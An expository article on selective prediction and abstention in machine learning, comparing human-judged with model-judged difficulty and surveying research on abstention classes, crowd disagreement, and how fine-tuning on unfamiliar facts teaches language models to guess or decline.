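# Human-judged and model-judged difficulty in abstention data for selective prediction

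## Selective prediction and two kinds of difficulty

In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer some of its inputs. Given a photograph of a dog and a list of breeds, an ordinary image classifier always returns a breed, while a selective classifier can abstain so that a person or a stronger model can take over. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) cites work on this idea from 1970 and gives medical diagnosis and engineering as fields where a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

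The hard part of selective prediction is deciding which inputs to decline. One approach is to have people mark examples that look too hard and train the system to abstain on similar inputs. This works only if the inputs people find hard are also the ones the model gets wrong, and there are reasons to doubt that they are.

### Coverage and selective risk

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) uses the running example of a classifier that sorts photographs into four dog breeds: Husky, Labrador, Dachshund and Retriever. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a classifier that can abstain as a pair of functions. In this example, the predictor *f* takes a photograph *x* and returns a breed, and the selection function *g* takes the same photograph and returns 1 or 0. The system answers with *f*(*x*) if *g* returns 1 and abstains by withholding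 it if *g* returns 0.

Two numbers describe how well the pair does. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answered inputs:

$$\phi(f,g) = E[g(x)] \qquad\qquad R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi(f,g)}$$

Here *E* is the average over the inputs the system will receive, *y* is the true breed, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Multiplying the loss by *g* removes any errors *f* would have made on declined photographs, and dividing by coverage gives the error rate on the answered ones. If the classifier receives 100 photographs, answers 80 and gets 4 of those wrong, its coverage is 0.8 and its selective risk is 4/80, or 5%.

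In practice, *g* is usually a threshold on confidence, the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest of these serves as the confidence. The system answers when confidence reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that confidence only has to rank the inputs properly, with the likely errors at the bottom, and doesn't have to be accurate as a probability.

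Raising the threshold normally lowers both risk and coverage, so a designer has to say which of them to hold fixed. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out the two standard versions of the task: cap the risk and answer as much as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. (A risk-coverage curve shows the whole trade-off at once.)

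Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this trade-off using a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. The network was right on 93.54% of held-out images when it answered everything. They then used about 5,000 labelled images to find a threshold that would keep the error rate under 1%, and tested it on roughly 5,000 others. The network answered 78.56% of these, and 0.92% of its answers were wrong.

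The model answered about 3,930 of the 5,000 images and made about 36 errors, whereas answering all 5,000 would have produced about 320. So of the roughly 1,070 images it declined, it would have got fewer than 300 wrong and nearly three in four right. A confidence threshold rejects images from a region where errors are common, but it also discards many correct answers.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the purpose of selective prediction as letting a model abstain on "more difficult-to-classify instances". The formula for selective risk includes only the loss of *f*, so "difficult" here means difficult for the model. If the model accepts an input that baffles every human annotator and classifies it correctly, that input increases coverage without adding any loss.

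### Ambiguity and outliers

A classifier should abstain in two different situations. In ambiguity abstention, more than one answer fits the input. Schuster's example is a dog whose size suggests a Retriever and whose coat suggests a Labrador. In outlier abstention, the input is too unlike the training data for any answer to be safe. A photograph of a cat is an outlier for the breed classifier, and none of its four answers is correct. An outlier can also be a dog. If all the training photographs were taken in summer, a dog in the snow may be very unlike anything in the training data.

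Schuster notes that detecting outliers and detecting ambiguity require different information. Detecting an outlier requires the training photographs but not their labels, because it depends only on how far the new photograph lies from the old ones. Detecting ambiguity requires the labels, and often the trained model as well, since a photograph is ambiguous for a model when it falls near a boundary learned in training. This causes some problems for hand-marking, because a person looking at a single photograph can see neither the training set nor the boundary.

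Many writers connect these situations with an older distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself and can't be removed by more information, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of someone who is evenly split on whether a coin will land heads or tails, and on whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary can settle only the second question. On the paper's account, a classifier that rejects outliers is responding to epistemic uncertainty, while one that rejects inputs with evenly matched class probabilities is mostly responding to aleatoric uncertainty.

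Ambiguity corresponds only roughly to aleatoric uncertainty. Hendrickx and colleagues count as ambiguity any region where the model can't recover the true relation between input and answer, including regions where the model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. Hüllermeier and Waegeman class that failure as epistemic uncertainty. They also show that whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. Two classes may overlap when the data contain one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added. For example, adding each dog's weight to its photograph may remove some of the "irreducible" confusion between two breeds. However, the richer model needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty goes up as aleatoric uncertainty goes down.

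Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, point out that two definitions of epistemic uncertainty, both with serious defenders, can give opposite results. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two hypotheses: a photograph certainly shows a Husky, or it certainly doesn't. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means how many hypotheses remain.

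Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to separate in measurements. Kirchhof and colleagues report experiments by Mucsányi and co-workers in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning that they put the inputs in almost the same order. The "epistemic" estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as the "aleatoric" ones did, although annotator disagreement is supposed to be a textbook case of aleatoric uncertainty.

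*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the two categories don't cover every case. Its example has a single yes-or-no unknown, with log 2 of uncertainty. No amount of the kind of data the system meets in use reduces that uncertainty, but one observation of another kind removes it. The uncertainty is therefore neither randomness nor something that more of the same data would fix. For abstention, "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are best treated as loose labels. "Ambiguous" and "outlier" are more useful because they describe where an input lies relative to a given model and its training data.

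### Measuring difficulty for people

Human-judged difficulty is how hard an input is for people. Researchers estimate it from disagreement, errors, response times or ratings, and these measures may not agree.

Disagreement is the easiest to collect, because many datasets already hold several people's labels for each item. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, turn the labels into a score called normalised vote entropy:

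$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

*K* is the number of possible labels and $p_i$ is the share of annotators who chose label *i*. The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes spread evenly over all the labels. One of their two datasets, FER+, consists of photographs of faces, with eight possible emotions and between three and ten raters per face. Suppose seven raters call a face surprised and three call it fearful. Then

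$$H = -\frac{0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3}{\ln 8} = \frac{0.250+0.361}{2.079} \approx 0.29$$

An even split between two emotions scores only 0.33, because the upper end of the scale is for votes scattered over all eight. This face's score may therefore look low for a vote in which three in ten people dissented. The average over the FER+ test faces is 0.247, so this face is a little more contested than average.

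The number of raters matters more than the formula suggests. If one person in ten would see a given face differently from the rest, three raters would still agree unanimously 73% of the time, and ten raters 35% of the time. With 51 raters, the number per image in Singh and Pakrashi's other dataset, CIFAR-10H (human votes on the CIFAR-10 test images), they would all agree less than once in two hundred tries. So a unanimous vote is strong evidence of an easy image in CIFAR-10H and fairly weak evidence in FER+. However, one careless click among 51 is enough to make an image "contested". Its entropy is then only 0.04, but a study that only counts the images with any disagreement will treat it the same as an image with an evenly split vote.

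Vote entropy also has a limitation that adding raters cannot fix, because it measures only whether they agree. If everyone mistakes a rare breed for a Husky, the entropy is zero. It is also zero when ten raters all guess "Labrador", whether they hesitated or were sure.

Error rates capture mistakes that raters share, provided that the correct answer comes from a source other than the raters. For dog breeds, a breeder's papers would be enough. For facial expressions, there is often nothing better than the majority vote, and then a rater's "error" is only a disagreement with the majority. Error rates also depend on the raters' expertise, since a vet may easily label a photograph that most casual annotators get wrong.

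Response time can reveal hesitation that the final answer hides. But long questions, slow readers and distractions also increase it, and a quick wrong answer makes an item look easy. Ratings are the most direct measure, since people say how hard an item was or how hard they expect it to be. However, a rating is an opinion, and someone who is confidently wrong will rate the item as easy. If raters must judge what a machine will find hard, they are predicting the behavior of a system whose workings they may never have seen.

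### Measuring difficulty for a model

Model-judged difficulty is how hard an input is for a given model. Confidence is the easiest measure of it to obtain, because it is available for every input and doesn't require the right answer. Singh and Pakrashi use the largest softmax probability. They also use the entropy of all the probabilities, which is the formula above with the model's probabilities in place of vote shares.

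Confidence is a flawed signal because models make confident mistakes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image network misclassified, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other as a stone wall with 88%. A single set of probabilities also doesn't show whether evidence is conflicting or missing. An even split between Labrador and Retriever may mean that the dog has features of both, or that the model has no useful evidence. Similarly, someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it would both give heads a probability of one half.

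The model's error rate on a question is closer to what selective risk measures than human-judged difficulty is. If a system's answers vary, as when a language model samples its words at random, one can estimate this rate by asking the same question twenty times and counting the failures. This requires an answer key and a lot of computing. The rate is of little use for a classifier that always returns the same label for the same photograph, since it can only be 0 or 1. Even when answers vary, the rate doesn't show which attempt will fail. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowing When to Quit* that the prompt alone often carries little information about where a chain of reasoning will go wrong, so they look for signs of failure while the model is still writing.

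Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2020), in *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems*, derive a graded difficulty score from a classifier's training. After each pass through the training data, they record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on a held-out example. They average these probabilities and subtract the average from 1. If the probabilities after three passes were 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average would be 0.7 and the difficulty 0.3. They treat an example as easy if the model gets it right from early on, and as hard if the model gets it right only at the end. They used only three passes, so each score rests on three numbers. The calculation also needs the correct answer, so it can score examples whose answers are known but not a new input when the model must decide whether to abstain.

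Another option is to train several models and pool their results. The ensemble's average loss shows how badly models of that kind do on an input, but calculating it again requires the correct answers. Singh and Pakrashi used disagreement among the models, which can be measured without those answers. They fine-tuned eight networks, treated each prediction as a vote and computed the same entropy as for people. This measure still misses mistakes that all the models share. On at least 103 of the 3,572 FER+ test faces, all eight networks agreed on an emotion that was not the human majority's choice. An ensemble also measures difficulty for a family of models, while abstention has to protect against the errors of the one model in use.

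Whether people and models find the same things hard depends on what is compared. Comparing human votes with model confidence relates two kinds of hesitation, while comparing human errors with model errors shows whether both fail on the same items. A study can therefore find a weak link on one comparison and a strong link on the other without contradicting itself.

### Who could set the labels?

An abstention label marks a training or test input on which the right response is to abstain. Schuster's version of training with such labels adds "abstention" as a fifth class alongside the four breeds. People label a photograph "abstention" by hand if it shows a cat, is blurred, or has a dog half out of the frame. The classifier then learns this class the same way it learns Husky.

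She sees two drawbacks. The labelling takes a lot of time and, more seriously, the samples that are hard for the algorithm are often, she writes, "easy for a human expert and vice versa". An expert therefore can't tell by looking which samples the machine will get wrong, so it is unclear how anyone should decide which samples get abstention labels.

Hand-made labels lower selective risk only to the extent that they catch more of the model's errors than random marking would. Suppose the breed classifier would get 10 of 100 photographs wrong, a person marks 10 photographs for abstention, and, for simplicity, the system declines exactly those. If all ten marked photographs are errors, selective risk drops from 10% to zero. If two are, the system makes 8 errors in 90 answers, a risk of 8.9%. If one is, which is the average result of marking at random, the risk is 9/90, still 10%, and the system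 has given up a tenth of its coverage without lowering its risk.

Schuster neither tests her claim nor cites an experiment that does. Varshney and colleagues make much the same claim to justify computing difficulty from the model, writing that human perception of difficulty "may not always correlate well with machine interpretation", but they don't test it either. The claim is plausible, since a dog in the snow is easy for a person to recognize but may be very hard for a model trained on summer pictures. But the argument depends on such cases being common, which is an empirical question.

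Schuster also allows an exception for fields where people do know what a typical abstention case looks like, such as a blurred image. The cat is arguably a stronger exception, because no breed on the list is correct for it, and a person can mark it for abstention with certainty without knowing anything about the model. Her objection applies where a correct answer exists and the only open question is whether this particular model will find it.

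Where, then, should the decision to abstain come from? There are three main views:

- People should mark the inputs that call for abstention, and the system should learn from these hand-made labels as it learns any other class.
- The labels should come from the model's own record, as when Varshney and colleagues score held-out examples by whether the model answered them correctly and train a second model to predict that score.
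- Nobody should label anything, and abstention should instead carry a fixed price or reward, as in the work of Davidov and colleagues, so that the system declines whenever answering has a lower expected payoff.

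## The case for letting people mark when a model should abstain

Some inputs call for abstention no matter which model receives them. A question may rest on a false assumption, a photograph may show something that isn't on the list of classes, or the people whose judgement defines the right label may disagree. Checking a model's answers against a key doesn't help here, because there is no single right answer. A person can often see the problem at once, and a system can learn from that person's verdict.

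### Adding an abstention class

Schuster illustrates the method with a classifier that sorts tumours into malignant and benign using two measurements, so each tumour is a point on a plane. If the classifier is trained on those two labels alone, it learns one line between the classes. If some of the training points are labelled "abstention" instead, it learns two lines, with an abstention region between the malignant and benign regions. It then outputs "abstention" for any new tumour that falls in that middle region.

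The loss function changes only to cover one more label, so in training it penalises abstaining on a tumour labelled benign as much as calling it malignant. Suppose that in some small region of the plane 42% of the training tumours are labelled malignant, 38% benign and 20% abstention. The average loss there is 0.58 for answering "malignant", 0.62 for "benign" and 0.80 for "abstention", so the classifier learns to answer "malignant" even though the two diagnoses are nearly tied. It abstains only where "abstention" is the most common label, so it copies the annotators' decisions and is only as good as those decisions.

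One advantage over a confidence threshold is that the abstentions are easier to explain. A threshold gives only one reason for declining an input, which is that confidence was too low. A classifier with an abstention class has linked features of the input to abstention, so the tools that show which part of a photograph led to "Husky" can also show which part led to "abstention". (Schuster notes that systems trained with a price on abstaining share this advantage.)

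Some early evidence also supports the method. *Pattern Rejection Strategies for the Design of Self-Paced EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Lotte et al., 2008) compared several ways of rejecting brain signals recorded while people imagined movements. A self-paced interface lets its user send a command at any moment, so it has to ignore brain activity that isn't a command. A rejection class did better than a separate classifier specialized in rejecting, which did better than thresholds on reliability. But this setting suits the method unusually well, because an experimenter who tells people when to imagine a movement also knows when they aren't sending a command.

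Schuster also cites *An approach to novelty detection applied to the classification of image regions* (Singh and Markou, 2004), though its system is a looser fit. The system recognized objects in video and rejected samples from classes it had no prior information about. People could then label some of the rejected samples as a new type of object to retrain the network. The system selected the samples, and people labeled them with the name of an object instead of marking that the model should abstain.

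### Labels that people can set in advance

In photographs, the clearest cases for abstention are blurred images and objects outside the task. Schuster's examples include a Bulldog, which isn't one of the four breeds on the list. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to label images of digits and allowed them to reject all ten digits. About 0.6% of the images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, ended up as "not a digit", as did 1.2% of the images from a synthetic collection designed to be ambiguous. The researchers deliberately included many hard images, so these shares are probably higher than in the full collections. An ordinary classifier would still return a digit for every one of the rejected images.

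A false premise can also make a question unanswerable. Nobody can correctly say how many medals France won at the 1916 Olympics, because those Games were cancelled due to World War I. More training won't give a model the number, and a person who knows about the cancellation can mark the question for abstention without seeing the model.

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, used this kind of judgement to build SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. They collected 2,858 candidate unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks. Three analysts judged each candidate independently, with search engines if they wanted them, and Yin and colleagues kept only the 1,032 that all three called unanswerable. They then sorted a random 100 of these by the reason for the missing answer:

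| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Whether you would prefer a trip into space or to the bottom of the sea |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| Philosophical | 23% | How god was born from nothingness |
| Imagination about the future | 15% | What the fastest transport will be in 2050 |
| Too many variables | 10% | How long $24 lasts someone who spends $3 or $5 a week |

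For the answerable part, they took 2,337 questions from three existing question sets, choosing the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions, which makes it harder for a model to separate the two groups by topic alone. They treated these questions as answerable because Wikipedia contains the answers.

The labels are less certain than they look in the examples. Nearly two-thirds of the candidates did not get all three votes, so answerability is often debatable even among people paid to judge it. Some of the retained questions are also debatable. The money in the last example lasts eight weeks at $3 a week and just under five at $5, and a reply giving both figures would be more useful than a refusal. Yin and colleagues also had two volunteers judge 100 of the questions in 30 minutes. The volunteers' average F1 was 84.93%, where F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that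 a judge catches with the share of the judge's "unanswerable" verdicts that are right. GPT-4 scored 75.47%. The volunteers, working quickly, did better than the best model of the time but didn't reproduce the labels exactly.

### Disagreement as information

On subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a post is hateful, annotators understand the input but disagree on the answer. Supporters of human labels argue that this disagreement is a reason to abstain, and that a confidence score doesn't capture it.

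Asking one person how sure they are may not reveal whether several people would disagree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Five annotators judged 225 sentence pairs and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and 4.67 when they split three to two, so people in split groups were somewhat less confident but still fairly sure of themselves.

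Giving annotators more evidence didn't resolve their disagreements either. When the same annotators judged each item again with the first sentence replaced by the photograph it described, they disagreed less on 63 items but more on 85. Riedler and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of the models they tested was only weakly related to human uncertainty.

*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses predicted human disagreement to decide when to abstain. Its base model is an ordinary classifier trained on majority votes. A second component, the crowd estimator, predicts how a group of people would divide over a new input. The system abstains when the base model's probabilities are too far from the predicted votes.

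One of their measures of the gap is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the crowd estimator predicts that 60% of people would call a post hateful, and the base model gives "hateful" a probability of 95%. The distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.95-0.60| + |0.05-0.40|\right) = 0.35$$

and the system may abstain because the model is much surer than people would be. However, if the model also gives 60%, the distance is zero and the system answers a question that divides everyone. To prevent this, Khurana and colleagues tried adding the entropy of the model's probabilities to the score. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.67 for the 60% prediction and 0.20 for the 95% one. The totals become 0.67 and 0.55, so both posts are now candidates for abstention, while a post on which model and crowd both give 95%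 scores only 0.20.

They compared the method with a confidence threshold by measuring the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. The right-hand column below gives the best version of the crowd method that they report for each test set:

| Test set | Confidence threshold | Crowd method |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (inference, about 100 votes per item) | 0.811 | 0.858 |
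| WANLI (inference, unseen) | 0.726 | 0.735 |
| ANLI (inference, unseen) | 0.281 | 0.335 |
| Hate speech, same sources as the training data | 0.930 | 0.929 |
| Davidson (hate speech, unseen) | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Founta (hate speech, unseen) | 0.770 | 0.791 |
| HateCheck (hate speech, unseen) | 0.570 | 0.726 |

The improvement on ChaosNLI is large when the required accuracy is high. At 90% accuracy, the model could answer only about 26 of the 312 test items using the confidence threshold, but about 111 using the version of the method based on total variation distance and entropy. The method brought no improvement on hate speech from familiar sources. It did better on unseen hate-speech sets, but for each of those sets, Khurana and colleagues chose which annotators to imitate based on which gave the best results. That choice may account for part of the smaller gains, though probably not for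 most of the gain on HateCheck.

It is also unclear how much of the ChaosNLI result comes from using human disagreement. The crowd estimator was trained on other ChaosNLI items with about 100 votes each, while the confidence threshold had no equivalent extra training. A second network trained on the same items to predict the base model's errors might have helped as much. Khurana and colleagues tested an error predictor of this kind on hate speech, where it roughly matched the confidence threshold, but left it out of the ChaosNLI comparison. The crowd estimator also takes its input from the base model's last internal layer. So the base model already held at least some information about which items people were likely to dispute, although its confidence didn't reflect it, and training on human votes allowed the estimator to extract it.

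Another way to use disagreement is to train the model on soft labels, which give each answer's share of people's votes instead of a single winning answer. Pavlovic and colleagues asked their annotators for "yes", "no" or "unsure" on each of the ten digits. In one version of their labels, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, and each person's values are scaled to add up to 1. Someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 therefore contributes two-thirds to 4 and one-third to 9. If a second person answers "yes" only to 4, the two average to a soft label of five-sixths for 4 and one-sixth for 9.

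Soft labels had improved classifiers in earlier studies, but relabeling a dataset also corrects some of its mistakes, which could explain the improvement. Pavlovic and colleagues separated these effects by also training networks on the winning answer from the new votes. They measured the gap between the human votes and the probabilities from LeNet, a small image network, using a score where zero is a perfect match. On MNIST images where annotators disagreed, the gap was 2.21 with the original labels, 1.66 with the new winning answers and 0.67 with soft labels. On unanimous images, it was about 0.18 with all three. Most of the improvement on the images where annotators disagreed therefore came from including the votes for the losing answers.

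This is partly to be expected, since a network trained on people's votes should get better at matching them. Accuracy on the disputed images rose much less, from about 74% to 77%. The networks were small and had no option to abstain, so the experiment shows that soft labels give more humanlike probabilities but doesn't test whether they improve abstention.

### The cost of labelling

Schuster is right that hand-labelling takes a lot of time. SelfAware required over 8,500 judgements to produce 1,032 unanswerable questions, or about eight for each question kept. ChaosNLI contains 4,500 items with 100 votes each, or 450,000 votes in total.

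Far fewer annotators can be enough, though. Pavlovic and colleagues found that about six per image improved the match with human votes, where earlier work had used about 50. For their roughly 5,500 images, that meant about 33,000 judgements instead of 276,000. Each judgement covered all ten digits and took more than a single click, which may be why so few people were enough. Khurana and colleagues trained a hate-speech model on soft labels made from one to five ordinary votes per post, and it did slightly worse at selective prediction than the model trained on majority votes, scoring 0.918 against 0.930.

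Labels generated by a model are even cheaper but may not be a good substitute. Pavlovic and colleagues used synthetic digits that came with machine-made soft labels, and the human majority chose a different digit on a third of the images. They note that this result applies to one way of generating labels, and that better methods might come closer to human judgement.

People can make some of these labels once and use them for many models, which is a stronger reply to the complaint about cost. For example, a Bulldog is not a Dachshund, however good the classifier becomes. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reported how often models declined the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, which had been released three years earlier. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on that measure. Labels based on a model's own errors, by contrast, can go out of date whenever the model changes.

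### Is an abstention class a way of suspending judgement?

Schuster's deeper objection is about what the system has learned. She draws on the philosophers Ferrari and Incurvati, who distinguish two reasons for not taking a side. In indeterminacy suspension, a person thinks the question has no answer. For example, someone might hold that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is neither true nor false. In epistemic suspension, a person thinks the question has an answer but that the evidence at hand doesn't reveal it.

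Schuster thinks labelled abstention resembles indeterminacy suspension. Marking a photograph "abstention" means that none of the breeds is an acceptable output for it, whatever the system may have learned about dogs. Abstention then becomes a defined answer, with its own training examples and the same penalty for getting it wrong. Ferrari and Incurvati argue that choosing "indeterminate" from a list that already includes it may not count as suspending judgement. Schuster contrasts labelled abstention with training that penalizes abstention but provides no labels for it, so that the system can decline to choose without treating "abstention" as the correct answer for the photograph.

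This objection matters little for the cases that people can mark in advance. "None of these" is the correct answer for a Bulldog in the four-breed task, and the user avoids a false answer whether or not that output counts as suspending judgement in the philosophical sense.

When an example has a correct answer, a label telling the model to abstain can become outdated as the training data improves. Suppose a person marks a photograph of a Labrador in the snow for abstention because the model has seen only summer pictures. The label is reasonable at that point, but if the developers later add winter pictures and retrain the model without removing the label, the correct answer "Labrador" will count as an error even though the model now has the evidence for it.

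### What would have to be true for ordinary errors

Most errors in ordinary use are of this second kind, in which a right answer exists and the model misses it. For these errors, hand-made labels have to do better than random marking, and a confidence threshold is a harder baseline to beat. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 experiment, the network would have been wrong on about 27% of the images that the threshold rejected. To do better than the threshold, people marking the same number of images would have to choose ones that the network gets wrong more than 27% of the time. Alternatively, they could supplement the threshold by finding some of the errors that the network makes with high confidence. In either case, the system would also have to recognize similar inputs later without anyone marking them.

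Accurate answerability labels are not enough to determine when a model should abstain. Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a random sample of SelfAware without documents to consult, and it answered only about 43% of the answerable questions correctly. A system that perfectly learned SelfAware's labels would attempt all of those questions, including the roughly 57% that GPT-4 got wrong.

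## The case for taking abstention labels from the model's own errors

Finding the answerable questions that a model gets wrong requires asking the model and checking its answers. Supporters of model-derived labels want to base abstention training on the results. They also argue that the usual alternative, training a model to copy people's answers, is harmful because it teaches the model to guess.

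### What a model learns by copying people

Developers pre-train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, often questions with answers that people have written. This training by imitation is called behavior cloning.

The people writing the answers draw on their own knowledge, while the model has to reproduce the answers from a different stock of knowledge. Suppose they are writing about where little-known painters were born. They look up a painter and write "She was born in Lyon." A model that learned nothing about this painter in pre-training can't see what the writer looked up, so the best imitation it can manage is an average over the possibilities:

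$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here *x* is a response and *h* is a fact that the writer may have found. $P(x\mid h)$ is how often writers who have found that fact give that response, and $P(h)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the fact. If the model gives Lyon 40%, Paris 35% and Nice 25%, a perfect imitator will name each city with that probability. Every answer will sound as confident as if the model had looked it up. The writers never wrote "I don't know", so $P(x\mid h)$ is zero for that response whatever *h* is, and the imitator will never write it, even if the model's probabilities are spread over a hundred cities.

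By the same calculation, a model learns to withhold answers when the writers know less than it does. If they answer "I don't know" to a question about a painter's birthplace that the model learned in pre-training, they train it to decline a question it could have answered. One set of demonstrations can have both effects, teaching a model to guess about painters and to decline questions about football that it could answer.

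Giving the model all the writer's information wouldn't entirely fix this. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic rarely uses a calculator, and a model that is bad at it will copy the habit even when it sees the same numbers. The problem is also hard to notice, because a guess reads like an informed answer.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts from pre-training, and fine-tuning to learning how to read answers off it. If the graph includes the genre of *Star Wars*, an example with the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to answer from the graph. If the graph doesn't include the spin-off film about Han Solo, an example with the answer "Solo" teaches the model to make up a title. Both answers are correct, and the people writing the examples usually can't tell which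 facts are in the model's graph.

*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) restates the argument and applies it to abstention. A developer can train a model to say "I don't know" to certain kinds of question, such as all questions about people, but Goldberg calls this a "very weak proxy" for declining questions the model can't answer. Copying another model's abstentions has a similar flaw. A small model trained on a GPT model's answers will learn to make up answers where only the GPT model had the facts, and may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but the GPT model couldn't.

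Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that developers need reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is scored on them. Goldberg objected to abstention labels on the grounds that nobody knows what the model knows. Model-derived labels are an attempt to answer that objection by measuring what the model knows.

Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two good objections. One was that fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights, so the model might learn that the film is called *Solo*. The other was that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, models fine-tuned on demonstrations hallucinated less than the base models, and less than models then trained further with reinforcement learning. Comparing whole models doesn't settle the matter, though, because the argument is about what happens on the questions a particular model can't answer.

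### Testing the argument on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, separated those questions from the rest. They used Llama 2 7B, a fairly small language model from Meta, and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 12 answers to each question from the model and used the number of wrong answers as a measure of how unfamiliar the question was.

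They then fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data:

- Every question has its correct answer.
- Familiar questions have their correct answers, and unfamiliar questions have "I don't know".
- The same number of questions have "I don't know", but the researchers chose them at random.

The model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined more often instead. The model trained on random labels also declined some questions, but about equally often whether or not they were familiar.

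Kang and colleagues attribute these results to blind guessing. A model that can't connect a question to its answer can still reduce its average training loss by giving all such questions the response that works best across the group. They tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved toward an even spread. When these answers were all B or C, the predictions moved toward half B and half C, even though the answers to the familiar questions still included all four letters.

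These experiments support both halves of the imitation argument. Correct answers to unfamiliar questions taught the model to guess, and "I don't know" labels on questions it could answer taught it to decline them. The random labels also show the worst case for hand-made labels, where people's choices have no connection with the model's errors. Real hand-made labels are probably better, but Kang and colleagues didn't test any. They also note that their explanation covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

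### Fine-tuning on new facts

An earlier experiment looked at whether learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a language model from Google, and a set of questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded a company. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with a different set of four sample questions and answers. For every prompt, they recorded the model's top answer, which it produces by always choosing the most probable next word, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They sorted the questions into four categories:

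| Category | Model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes correct | 23% | The capital of Toledo District |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never correct, but a sampled answer sometimes is | 17% | What work Scott McGrew does |
| Unknown | No answer ever correct | 36% | Where Benedict is located |

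They then fine-tuned the model on sets of the same size with different shares of Unknown questions, always with the correct answers. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. When training stopped early, when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the Unknown examples had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, it learned them all and got worse on other questions. After 50 passes through a set that was half Unknown questions, test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

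Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a regression:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}$$

|*D*| is the number of training examples, and $N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the set is Unknown, learning that half costs 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. This matches the fall from 43.0% to 38.8%, although the regression was based on runs that included this one. The harm also extended to types of fact that weren't in the training set, where the two effects were 3.2 and −3.0. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers without knowledge behind them.

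More recent work casts doubt on that reading. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same kind of harm in three newer models. In the main one, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they left the new facts out.

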